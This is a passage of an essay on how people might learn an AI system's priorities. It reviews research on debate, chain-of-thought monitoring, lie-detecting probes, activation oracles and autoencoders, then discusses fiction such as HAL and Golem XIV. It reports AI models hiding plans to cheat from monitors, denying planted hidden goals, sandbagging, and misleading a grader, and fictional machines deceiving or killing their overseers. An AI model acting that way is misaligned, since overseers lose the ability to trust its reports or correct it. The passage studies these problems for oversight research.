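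The new experiments did not use a hidden text. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions came from ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, which was the correct answer, or merely supported exploratory research. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges picked an answer, read the debate and picked again. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for one of the two answers whether or not it was true. The study collected 507 human judgments over five experiments, and many more from AI judges.

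| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people, but probably by less than the 16-point rise suggests. Those who read debates started well below 50%, so even random second answers would have raised their score. They finished about nine points ahead of those who heard from a single adviser. A judge who is right 58% of the time is not much use to an authority deciding whether to flood a farm. Confidence helps somewhat in identifying correct answers. About 75% of the most confident answers after a debate were correct, but only about a quarter of the answers were that confident.

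The results for AI judges were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but Gemma's almost certainly wasn't. This matters because an authority with a thousand gate movements a year would be tempted to automate the judging. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, the only copy with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only copy with the wrong answer corrected it just 18% of the time. Panels of different models did better. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change their minds.

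Debate reveals very little about priorities. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to argue for, so its arguments don't show what it wants. If the authority instead held a debate about whether the machine cares about the farm, both sides would have to cite the same record of behaviour, which fits several accounts equally well. Two copies of one machine might also both prefer that people go on trusting it.

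### Reading the machine's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An engineer who reads it may be able to follow an inference that she couldn't have made herself, which narrows an inference gap. She may also learn about the model's aims, as investigators did with the agents that set up an unauthorised message board.

Checking a model's reasoning only works if the reasoning is complete and honest. When OpenAI penalised a coding model for mentioning its plans to cheat, the model stopped mentioning them and carried on cheating. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites several cases in which developers of leading models applied this kind of pressure by accident.

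In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning. If the dam machine can forecast a failure without writing anything down, the engineers may have nothing to read except its internal states.

### Testing whether the machine believes its own denial

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe learns from labelled examples to detect one kind of information in them. The impossibility theorem for training on behaviour doesn't rule out this kind of inspection.

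Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Their 163,016 training examples were mostly artificial conversations in which the text shows whether the model is lying. For example, a model might misreport a search result from earlier in the conversation.

The researchers then tested the probes on lies that no reader could detect. They used eight versions of a language model, each of which had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. Each version denied them all, so the same words could be a lie from one version and the truth from another. The researchers hid the model's written reasoning from the probe and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They measured how often a probe scored a lie higher than an honest denial, which would happen 50% of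 the time by guessing.

On five of the eight versions, the probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7%. They scored 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on a version that was supposed to underperform in maths on purpose. A much simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to answer "No" and "Yes" to the follow-up question, did about as well. Its typical score was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the most flexible probe. The models were apparently not very good at hiding what they believed.

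Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that in the maths version the probe was probably working correctly, and that the model didn't believe it had the goal its developers had tried to give it. When they showed the model an example of its own hidden behaviour, the score rose to 93%. So a machine might be sincerely mistaken about its priorities. Even a perfect lie detector would show only that the dam machine believed it cared about the farm, and that belief might be wrong.

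Another version steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs when they asked about graphics chips, but behaved normally with users on a free plan. When the model thought it was talking to a business customer, the probe caught 94% of its false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the model thought it was talking to a free user, the probe caught only 2% of its false denials. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different character with free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. An engineer who questioned the dam machine in a quiet week might likewise learn nothing about the priorities that guide it in a flood.

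In these tests the researchers also knew which goals to ask about. An engineer can ask whether the machine is pursuing a particular goal, such as a target water level, only if that goal has occurred to her.

Somebody had planted all eight goals, so real concealment may look different. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. Showing them examples of truthful answers to other questions, or training them to be honest about unrelated subjects, made them tell the truth more often. When asked to judge their own answers, the models spotted falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. But no technique got rid of all the false answers.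 The researchers could measure this because another model had supplied the facts, but nobody could supply the facts about a cavity that only the dam machine knows about.

### Asking a second model about the first

An activation oracle lets people ask about a model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, explain how it works:

1. They run the model they want to examine on some text and copy its activations.
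2. They insert those activations into a prompt for a second model, the oracle, together with a question such as "What is the model's goal?"
3. The oracle writes an answer.

The oracle learns from about a million questions with known answers. Some are about a model's instructions, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some are about which words come before or after the activations. The researchers hope it will then be able to answer questions whose answers nobody knows.

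In a test on 20 models, each of which had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. The oracle had not been trained on any of these models.

An oracle is also a language model with faults of its own. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles invent things and give vague answers. Oracles can also be hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the text that the first model was reading and infer a plausible answer from it. If the dam machine's activations led an oracle to report a leak, the engineers would want to know whether the machine had detected one or had only been reading an inspection manual.

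Oracles also don't report how confident they are. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence. The best was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. We can easily list the answers for a leak, but we can't for a property of the river that has no name. In that case, the most reliable guide is how often twenty separate answers agree.

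In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle does worse if it trains on the particular machine it will have to read. In their clearest case, an ordinary oracle recovered a model's secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with other secret words recovered it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret word recovered it only 35% of the time. The word was still detectable inside the oracle, but the oracle had learned not to report it.

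A possible explanation is that the word was present in every training example, so it never helped the oracle tell one example from another. If so, the same could happen with priorities. A machine that always aims for a target water level might carry some trace of that aim in everything it computes, and an oracle trained on that machine might learn to ignore that trace.

### Descriptions that a second program can turn back into activations

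Unlike oracles, natural language autoencoders don't need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two programs. One turns a model's activations into an English description, and the other tries to recover the activations from the description alone. A description counts as good if the recovered activations are close to the originals, so nobody has to know in advance what the activations represent.

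Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method on a model whose behaviour looked dishonest. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, it had worked out the answer before it used the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. Another technique, which traces what contributed to an answer, supported the first part of this account. The model had still broken an instruction to report results accurately, but it had done so because it had already worked out the correct answer.

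The same method made another model look worse. Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without using macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it hadn't. The method's descriptions included reasoning about how to mislead the grader, although the model hadn't written any such reasoning.

The method can also help to show why a model behaves well. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of runs of an evaluation for destructive coding, though it never said so. The figure for ordinary conversations was under 1%. This is useful to anyone worried that a model behaves well only when it is being watched. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these percentages are good only for comparisons and don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

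In the most direct test of priorities, researchers examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. It had learned from invented research about 52 supposed biases in the programs that score AI answers, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. It then learned to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to find the single motive behind dozens of odd habits. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for reading internal states. This is real progress on a very hard problem, but the auditor still usually failed. The result also depended on which stage of the model's processing the autoencoder read, since one that read a later stage found some of the biases but not the motive.

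The descriptions are also often wrong, and sometimes include quotations that aren't in the text the model was reading. People can check a quotation against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking that way. The researchers therefore trust general themes, especially recurring ones, more than details.

### More knowledge than priorities

Some of these tools can reveal knowledge that a machine can't state. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a small model blog posts, old books and essays by foreign learners of English, and asked it to estimate the blogger's age, the book's historical period and the learner's native language. The model usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations, written by an autoencoder, than when it read the text. It had apparently picked up clues that it couldn't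 use when asked. This is encouraging for an inference gap, because the dam machine might also be unable to explain how it detects a leak.

More training doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that after a while, further training could make descriptions better for recovering activations but worse for identifying a book's period. Training rewards whatever helps recover the activations, but an auditor may need other information.

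The tools do worse with questions about what a model would have done in other circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether the tools help predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. An AI predictor that used an activation oracle, an autoencoder or another tool did no better than one that only read the conversation. This held for both models examined and for predictors from three companies.

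This limitation is serious for anyone studying priorities, because the face-value machine and the town-first machine would act differently only in other circumstances. A description that mentions a leak doesn't show how likely the machine thinks a failure is, and an oracle's confidence in its answer doesn't show how confident the machine is about the leak. Chalmers's thought log would include the machine's probability, but nobody can build such a log yet.

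Researchers can sometimes test a model's motive with an experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with instructions that included a reward for even numbers. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the autoencoder's description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", turned both versions back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's processing. It then gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence about its motive than the description alone, because the researchers changed how the model represented the reward, and its choice changed. But small changes to the prompt affected the behaviour, and it couldn't be reproduced on the public version of the model.

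None of these tools does much about a concept gap. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an autoencoder uses ordinary English, where some earlier methods used a dictionary learned from the model. Its output is easy to read, but it can only roughly paraphrase a concept that has no English name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that some of the information in activations may be impossible to put into words.

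### Teaching people the machine's concepts

Researchers can try to teach people a machine's concepts instead of translating them into words people already have. Lisa Schut and colleagues did this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched its internal states for patterns that distinguished its preferred lines of play from weaker ones. They kept a pattern only if it was uncommon in human games and another chess program could learn it from examples. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each remaining pattern.

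Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. Then they saw AlphaZero's moves for positions of the same kind, and finally they tried new positions. All four did better at the end than at the beginning. The researchers didn't have to name or define the concepts, since the grandmasters learned from examples.

The study had only four participants and no control group that practised without AlphaZero's moves, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new concepts. It is still the best evidence that people can narrow a concept gap. Engineers could try something similar by comparing days when the river's unnamed property was high with days when it was low, until they could recognise the difference themselves.

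The engineers would find it harder than the grandmasters did to tell whether they had succeeded. In chess, a strong program can confirm that a move is good, and everybody already knows that AlphaZero's goal is to win. The grandmasters learned how it pursues that goal, which they share. If the engineers learned to recognise the property of the river, they would understand the machine's plan better, but they would still have to find out whether it valued that property for its own sake.

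### Checking an answer that nobody can follow

People can sometimes confirm an answer without narrowing any of the gaps, as with the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is written in a language called Lean, and a small program at the centre of Lean accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People have to trust that program and read the final statement and its definitions to make sure that it is the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't have to read the steps in between.

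Mathematicians who check a proof with Lean don't have to trust whoever wrote it. An AI that wanted to fool them would have as much trouble getting a false step past Lean as an honest one would. This makes the method very useful across an inference gap. But because the check works whatever the author's motives are, we learn nothing about those motives when a proof passes. Lean would have accepted Claude's proof whether Claude was trying to help mathematics or to win people's trust.

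A comparable check for priorities would need a precise statement to prove. To prove that the machine gives the farm at least half the weight it gives the town, somebody would first have to define which numbers inside the machine amount to giving weight to a farm, and no accepted theory does this. Without one, Lean could certify a proof about a network's activations, and engineers could still disagree about whether the result had anything to do with the machine's priorities.

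People could try to avoid the problem by proving something about the machine's behaviour, for instance that it never floods a farm when its sensors show that the dam is sound. That guarantee would be very useful, but proving it for a large neural network is far beyond current methods. It also wouldn't settle what the machine's priorities are, because even a complete account of its behaviour leaves that open.

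The authority could ask for a more modest proof about a particular flood. Given an agreed model of the embankment and the river, the machine might be able to prove that every schedule of gate movements that spared the farm would have let the pressure rise too high. Engineers could check the proof by computer even if they couldn't follow it, but it would be only as good as the model. If it held up, they would know the machine hadn't passed over a safe way to spare the farm. They still wouldn't know whether it would have used one, because a machine that cared only about its target water level could have produced the same proof.

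## Stories that disclose what the machine knew

Unlike the people below the dam, who may never find out why its machine flooded the farm, readers of fiction usually get an explanation, because an author can invent a puzzling machine and then explain it. Disclosure here means the point in a story where the audience learns what the machine knew or wanted all along. Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) with its sequel *2010*, and many episodes of the television series *Person of Interest* (2011 to 2016) are all built around a disclosure. They all reveal less about the machine's priorities than people tend to remember.

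### Asimov's Machines and their small errors

In 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy, one for each region. They obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed some small failures. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden are producing too little, and a food plant at Tientsin is laying people off.

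Deseret News (2026) introduces the plot by saying that the Machines are "starting to glitch". Byerley also begins with this reading, the "mistake" reading from the dam. The head of research at the firm that makes robots tells him that the Machines can't make errors, but that no human could check, because engineers used one artificial brain to design a more complicated one and repeated this ten times. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the surplus steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

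After touring the four regions, Byerley blames people instead. Several of the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, so he concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit them. He wants to outlaw the Society.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him he is wrong. A Machine learns from every act of disobedience and allows for it in its next answer, so nobody can sabotage the economy by disobeying. The Machines must therefore be causing the failures deliberately. They now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, and humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them. So they are easing their enemies out of important jobs, as gently as they can, and keeping quiet about it because the truth would make people unhappy.

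Calvin says this on the last pages, and readers have good reason to trust her. Googe (2017), in a thesis on Asimov's robots, describes her as the main human character who interacts with them. But when Byerley objects that she doesn't know any of this, she admits that she is guessing, based on a lifetime's experience with robots. Earlier that evening, she had told him that her one method was virtually useless on the Machines because they have so little personality.

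Some details do support her. Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal and a member of the Society, lost his position after a cave-in. He insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that it had since changed its answer. If he was honest, this is the best independent evidence in the story, though the official who mentions it assumes he was making excuses. Vrasayana, a factory owner who also belonged to the Society, went out of business after a Machine failed to warn him about a more efficient competitor.

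Other details don't fit so well. Calvin never explains the layoffs at Tientsin, and the local official gives an ordinary reason for them, that the yeast industry has grown twentyfold and become harder to plan. The story also includes a real mistake, in which a project in Mexico ran short of workers because there were too few women nearby and nobody had thought to give the Machine data about that. Byerley looks for Society members only among people connected with failures, and doesn't ask how many other members are doing well. Calvin makes one prediction that Byerley could test, that any attempt to suppress the Society will keep running into trouble, but the story ends before he tries.

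Even if the failures are deliberate, they don't show what the Machines care about. Calvin says that their first care is "to preserve themselves, for us", and her case for their good intentions depends entirely on "for us". A Machine that cared only about its own survival would also get rid of its enemies, and would do it gently to avoid alarming everyone else. The refusal to explain isn't evidence of good intentions either, since a Machine with something to hide could refuse just as easily.

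The First Law rules out a selfish Machine. Every character accepts the law, but none of them has checked that it survived ten rounds of redesign. Readers can be confident that the Machines mean well mostly because Asimov made the law a fixed feature of his world.

### HAL's secret and HAL's motives

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery, kills four of its five astronauts. The two who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, don't know the real purpose of their mission. Scientists have dug up an alien object on the Moon. It sent a signal into deep space, and Discovery is going to investigate. HAL knows this, and in the novel, as SparkNotes points out, so do the three hibernating astronauts.

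Viewers have already seen the object on the Moon, but they don't know what anyone has told HAL. When HAL reports a fault in the antenna's control unit and the astronauts find none, it seems to have made a mistake. After it kills Poole and switches off the sleepers' life support, it seems murderous, or perhaps frightened, because the astronauts had been planning to disconnect it. Bowman hears a recorded briefing by Heywood Floyd, a senior space official, only after he has disconnected HAL. Szczerbakiewicz (2026), in *Daisy, Daisy, I'm Crazy*, argues that the recording shifts responsibility for HAL's actions to mission control on Earth. The recording reveals what HAL knew but doesn't explain why HAL killed anyone.

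The film's director, Stanley Kubrick, was comfortable with this. In *The Film Director as Superstar*, Gelmis asked him whether he had tried to be ambiguous. Kubrick replied that ambiguity was unavoidable in such a non-verbal film, and valuable because it let viewers fill in the experience for themselves. He did have a motive in mind for HAL, though, and said that it had an emotional crisis because it couldn't accept evidence of its own fallibility. Szczerbakiewicz, drawing on work by Lawrence Ratna, adds a financial reason for the ambiguity. The script included signs that HAL was mentally ill, such as a paranoid fear of the astronauts, but Kubrick removed them because he was afraid of losing IBM's support.

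Szczerbakiewicz suggests another motive, that HAL thinks betraying the mission would be worse than killing the crew. In this account, HAL nearly confides in Bowman, then reports the antenna fault in a desperate attempt to change the subject. Because the film doesn't explain HAL's motive, it can support readings of HAL as proud, mad or loyal.

The narrator of Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, can see into HAL's mind. In a passage in LitCharts' *2001*, hiding the truth gives HAL a feeling that people would call guilt. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020) quotes the passage that follows, in which HAL begins to make mistakes but would have denied it, "like a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms". When the astronauts threaten to disconnect it, HAL decides to defend itself and finish the mission alone.

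This gives readers something close to Chalmers's "thought log", but it doesn't settle HAL's priorities. HAL wants to end its inner conflict, stay conscious and complete the mission, and the quoted passages don't show which of these it would give up for the others. Dennett and Stork consider insanity, brainwashing and self-defence as possible excuses. They add that HAL may have believed the mission would fail without it. If so, it might have accepted disconnection once the mission was safe, whereas it would not have if it had only feared unconsciousness. They also leave open whether HAL is sincere when it tells Bowman it is enthusiastic about the mission.

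A well-known explanation of HAL's behaviour comes from Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which a later expedition reaches the abandoned ship and HAL's expert, Dr Chandra, repairs HAL. Floyd sums up Chandra's findings in a secret memo. HAL's designers had built it to process information without concealing anything, but the government had ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. Unable to resolve the conflict, HAL invented the antenna fault to cut off contact with the people monitoring it on Earth. Then it presumably decided to kill the crew, though Floyd concedes that "we can only guess at this".

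Several things weaken the memo as evidence:

- Floyd isn't a computer specialist. He relies on Chandra, who he complains is defensive about HAL.
- Floyd had objected to the secrecy at the time, and reminds his reader of this, so the diagnosis proves him right.
- Chandra has erased HAL's memories from the moment the trouble began. When he asks HAL about the antenna fault, it has no recollection of one, so nobody can compare the diagnosis with HAL's own account.

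The two novels disagree. The narrator of the first calls deliberate error "unthinkable" for HAL, while Floyd, in the second, calls the false report "a direct lie".

The film version of *2010* comes closer to testing the explanation. Mind Matters (2026) describes how Chandra again traces the killings to a conflict between secrecy and honesty. Later the crew need HAL's help to leave Jupiter, but HAL wants to stay and study what is happening there. Chandra finally tells it the truth, including that it will probably be destroyed if they leave it behind, and according to Mind Matters, HAL then agrees to the launch. We would expect this if enforced secrecy had caused the earlier trouble, and it counts against the idea that HAL puts its own survival first. But this is a single trial, and Chandra had already repaired HAL and erased part of its memory.

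### A number and a congressman

In *Person of Interest*, a programmer called Harold Finch has built a computer, the Machine, that predicts violence from surveillance data. It gives Finch and his colleagues only an identity number. The number might belong to a future victim or a future killer, and they have to follow the person to find out which.

The episode "Death Benefit" (2014) adds a third possibility. The number belongs to Roger McCourt, a congressman who heads the House Rules Committee and has spoken against government surveillance. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* describes the opening as a simple, old-fashioned episode, so regular viewers will probably expect the team to protect him. The summary on the Person of Interest Wiki shows how that expectation turns out to be wrong.

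| What Finch's team finds out | What the number now seems to mean |
|---|---|
| Armed men from Decima, a private intelligence company, are following McCourt | Decima is going to kill him |
| Decima has ordered the men to protect him | The only people threatening him are Finch's team |
| He has accepted share tips in return for speeding up a law that would help Decima's own computer, Samaritan | He is a culprit, though not a violent one |
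| He refuses to drop the law, even for money | The Machine may want him dead |

Finch, who designed the Machine, admits that it might ask for a death if that would save far more lives, but he still refuses. He tells the others that if the Machine wants murder, "that's a place I can't go". His colleague Sameen Shaw suggests trusting the Machine. John Reese is ready to shoot, because people have died when they failed to act before. He goes into McCourt's room with a gun, and the scene ends. Viewers don't learn that McCourt is alive until he telephones a senator to promise that the law will pass. Samaritan then gets trial access to New York's surveillance feeds, and its owner tells his staff to use it to find Finch.

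The wiki's page on the episode presents the Machine's "directive to kill McCourt" as an established fact and says that obeying it would have stopped Samaritan and prevented mass casualties. The episode shows that sparing McCourt helped Samaritan, but not what the Machine wanted. Finch had evidence of illegal share dealing, for example, so the number could have been a request to expose McCourt.

If the Machine wanted McCourt dead, it also had a better way to ask. It can speak directly to another ally, Root, who during the episode tells Shaw where to find the others, just in time to rescue them and McCourt. Shaw says she would easily have killed him a few months earlier, and the Machine could presumably have sent her that instruction through Root too. The absence of such an instruction is some evidence against the murderous reading, much as the missing telephone call was evidence against the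 dam machine. It is not conclusive, since the Machine might have wanted Finch's team to make the decision themselves.

The apparent order shocked the Doux Reviews (2014) reviewer, who had come to "profoundly trust the Machine". The reviewer trusted it because Finch designed it to do good and it had done only good so far. Bostrom's problem applies to that record, since a machine waiting for its chance would have the same one. Finch's design is more informative, but Finch himself can't say whether it allows murder.

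Fans in an online discussion titled *Person of Interest* note that the Machine had predicted a mass-casualty event before "Death Benefit", and that the event happens in a later episode. This is good evidence of what the Machine could foresee, but it doesn't tell us what the Machine wanted anyone to do about McCourt.

### Does disclosure mislead?

All these plots depend on the machine telling the people it affects very little. Asimov's Machine declines to explain, HAL is under orders to keep a secret, and Finch's Machine gives him only a number. If it could send him a paragraph instead, the plot of "Death Benefit" would be resolved almost immediately. Because the machine can't or won't explain itself, an expert has to interpret it, and the audience has to wait for the truth. The experts, Calvin, Chandra and Finch, each know their machine better than anyone else does.

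This arguably gives people a false idea of real machines. Authors seldom write a mystery in which the answer is a stuck gauge, so an experienced reader who sees a fictional computer do something strange expects a hidden reason, and is usually right. The same expectation would mislead an onlooker at the dam. If she believed that dangerous hidden leaks occur in 20 dry months out of 1,000, instead of 10, then on the figures used earlier she would think a flood as likely from a careful machine as from an indifferent one. Seeing a flood would therefore not help her judge which kind of machine was running the dam.

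Readers of a mystery also know that they will get an explanation by the last page, so they can enjoy not knowing and put off judging the machine. Sceptical theists warn that a good reason could exist without our ever seeing it. A river authority faces that possibility, and it still has to decide whether to leave its machine in charge of the gates.

Audiences may demand less evidence about friendly machines too. PopOptiq praised "Death Benefit" for finally showing why Samaritan was dangerous, since viewers couldn't take that on faith. The reviewer who trusted the Machine was willing to believe it was good largely because of its record. These are different people, so the contrast is weak evidence, but a series told from the Machine's side might encourage this kind of double standard.

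We can see how an interpreter goes wrong only if we know the right answer. Researchers plant hidden goals in language models for this reason, and a story that reveals what its machine knew does something similar. Byerley's sabotage theory is persuasive until Calvin offers another explanation for the same failures. A reader who believed it may be slower to accept the first plausible account of a real machine.

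Disclosure does not always excuse the machine, either. Learning HAL's secret makes the killings easier to understand, but hardly anyone would conclude that HAL was right to kill the crew. The revelation reflects worse on the officials who gave HAL information, withheld it from the people living with HAL, and ordered HAL to keep it secret. This lesson about observation gaps is useful whatever HAL cared about most.

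The works also offer less certainty than the objection assumes. Calvin and Floyd both admit to guessing, and Finch never gets an answer in the episode. Much of the certainty comes from people retelling the stories, as when a fan page presents Reese's suspicion as a directive. A few reviews can't show whether audiences then carry that certainty over to real machines, which would have to be tested in experiments.

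The criticism that these stories mislead people is most convincing when it concerns how often hidden reasons exist. A story can accurately show how one missing fact changes the meaning of an act and still leave readers expecting such facts far too often. A writer can avoid this by never explaining the machine, but then readers cannot check their interpretations.

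## Stories that leave the machine's reasons out of reach

A writer who never explains a machine may have no explanation to give, because they would have to think the thoughts of a mind much cleverer than their own before they could write them down.

Vernor Vinge, after whom "Vingean uncertainty" is named, ran into this problem early in his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory. According to Olson, in *Singularity*, a computer gives the chimp human intelligence, and all the chimp really wants to do is read. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human being to get the same treatment. In a passage reprinted in LessWrong's *Vinge's Law*, he recalls that he once tried something similar and got a rejection letter from the editor John W. Campbell that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

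Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage or show them as children, in disguise, or senile (as one television comedy did). Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. He allows some limited ways of cheating. For example, the novelist Larry Niven noticed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes faster thinking much easier to write than deeper thinking.

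The rule limits how an author can portray a machine's thoughts much more than how they can portray its priorities. Asimov couldn't have written out his Machines' calculations, but he could decide that they meant well. When an author leaves a superhuman mind's aims obscure, it is usually by choice.

Some authors show only the effects of the mind's actions, or narrate through a character who understands very little of it. Others let the mind talk to people in simplified terms, or reverse the roles and make humans the superior minds. Most of the stories below combine several of these methods.

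### A machine that lectures and a machine that won't answer

Stanisław Lem's "Golem XIV", which he expanded into a book in 1981, is written as a volume from 2047. The English version, in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, consists of two lectures by a computer, a foreword by a scientist who is fond of it, a less friendly introduction by a general, instructions for visitors, and an afterword by another scientist, Richard Popp.

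The American military spends $276 billion on the Golem computers, which it builds to plan its wars. The designers build obedience into them, much as evolution built drives into humans, so that no machine can reason its way out of it. They don't teach the machines ethics. A professor warns that a clever enough computer might find an indirect way around such commands, but the government ridicules him, and the early models pass their tests. Then Golem XII measures a general's intelligence and refuses to work with him. Golem XIV is supposed to plan the next year's nuclear attacks, but it announces that it has no interest in American supremacy and doesn't change its mind when people threaten to dismantle it.

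Golem, a war computer, loses interest in war. It has also gradually taken over its own construction without telling anyone. When a congressional committee asks about this, Golem compares itself to Daedalus, who didn't tell King Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax. The general holds the concealment against Golem, while Irving Creve, who wrote the foreword, thinks that trying to make Golem a slave was far worse. Neither can learn much about Golem's aims from the concealment, because a peaceful machine that feared dismantling and a hostile one waiting for its chance would both have kept quiet.

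Golem moves to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and gives lectures. Its manner reveals little about it because it adapts its manner to its audience. It has no feelings but imitates them because this helps people understand it more accurately. Dials in the lecture room accurately show how much power Golem is using and how much of it is taking part in the session, but visitors are instructed not to read too much into them. A low reading doesn't indicate the quality of Golem's remarks, and a sudden jump usually means that it has started working with another research group.

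Even the people closest to Golem disagree about whether it is interested in people. Popp thinks it isn't, because it can learn nothing essential from them. Creve thinks it is very interested, though in the species and not in individuals. Golem says that a vastly superior mind can't tell a weaker one anything about the matters it considers essential, and that it is inclined to say nothing because it knows how much a simplification would destroy.

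A second and more powerful computer, Honest Annie ("Annie" is short for "annihilator"), stops responding after nine months of training. Golem manages some contact with it, but finds this about as hard as people find talking to Golem, so Golem too has to guess about a mind above its own.

In the book's best puzzle, a group sets out to blow up both machines. The brakes on its truck jam, a radio transmitter breaks down, two members catch meningitis, others get caught in a fire, and the dynamite goes off early and kills four people. On a map, each accident is further from the Institute than the last. A physicist in the group decides that these can't be ordinary accidents. Popp agrees, and blames Annie. He argues that Golem would have stopped the attackers too subtly for anyone to notice a pattern, while Annie swatted them like flies, without considering what they wanted.

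Popp admits that his evidence is circumstantial, and it is weaker than he makes it sound. He argues that the clumsy defence points to Golem's innocence, but Golem could have been clumsy on purpose if it had wanted people to suspect Annie. His confidence really comes from having known Golem for years, which he says he can't put into words.

After Golem's last lecture, both machines draw extra power for a few minutes one night and then go silent for good. Newspapers report a suicide. Television commentators say Golem was already breaking down when it gave the lecture, and dismiss the hardest parts as paranoid raving. The attackers, who now have an atomic bomb, think the silence is a trick to make them use the telephone, and most of them believe this for months. Popp thinks the lecture was a farewell and that the machines left, though he doesn't know whether they survived. Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*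 calls the departure "inexplicable". Popp offers an explanation, but neither he nor Lem's readers can check it.

### Reading the machines' mail

Iain M. Banks's novel *Excession* (1996) shows readers much of what the Minds, the superhuman computers that run a rich galactic society called the Culture, say to each other in private. The Culture's citizens can tell the Minds to stop monitoring their conversations, and *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, says "it appears" that the Minds comply. The citizens would have a hard time finding out if the Minds didn't.

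Much of *Excession* consists of messages between Minds, so a reader might hope to learn what they care about when no human is listening. Walton (2013) compares this with Samuel Richardson's eighteenth-century novels in letters, where private correspondence seems to be a reliable record of the heroine's virtue. Spy stories, with their codes and false identities, made such correspondence harder to trust, and *Excession* is partly a spy story.

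A mysterious sphere appears in space and does things that should be impossible. A committee of Minds called the Interesting Times Gang takes charge. Some of its members are secretly using the crisis to tempt the Affront, a species that enjoys cruelty, into a war that the Culture will win. The conspirators' messages are authentic, but they are written for colleagues who mustn't find out about the plot. Other Minds become suspicious and must work out whom to trust. One ship, the *Sleeper Service*, looks like a harmless eccentric that arranges its sleeping passengers into historical scenes, but it has been loyal all along and has spent decades secretly building a fleet of warships.

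The New Atlantis also says that no Mind in these books ever harms a person, which is hard to reconcile with a plot to start a war. The conspirators could answer that they wanted to end the Affront's cruelty, and readers know enough about the Affront to take that answer seriously. Even with all the relevant facts, readers can still disagree about whether the conspirators were good. In this respect *Excession* goes further than a story in which one missing fact explains everything.

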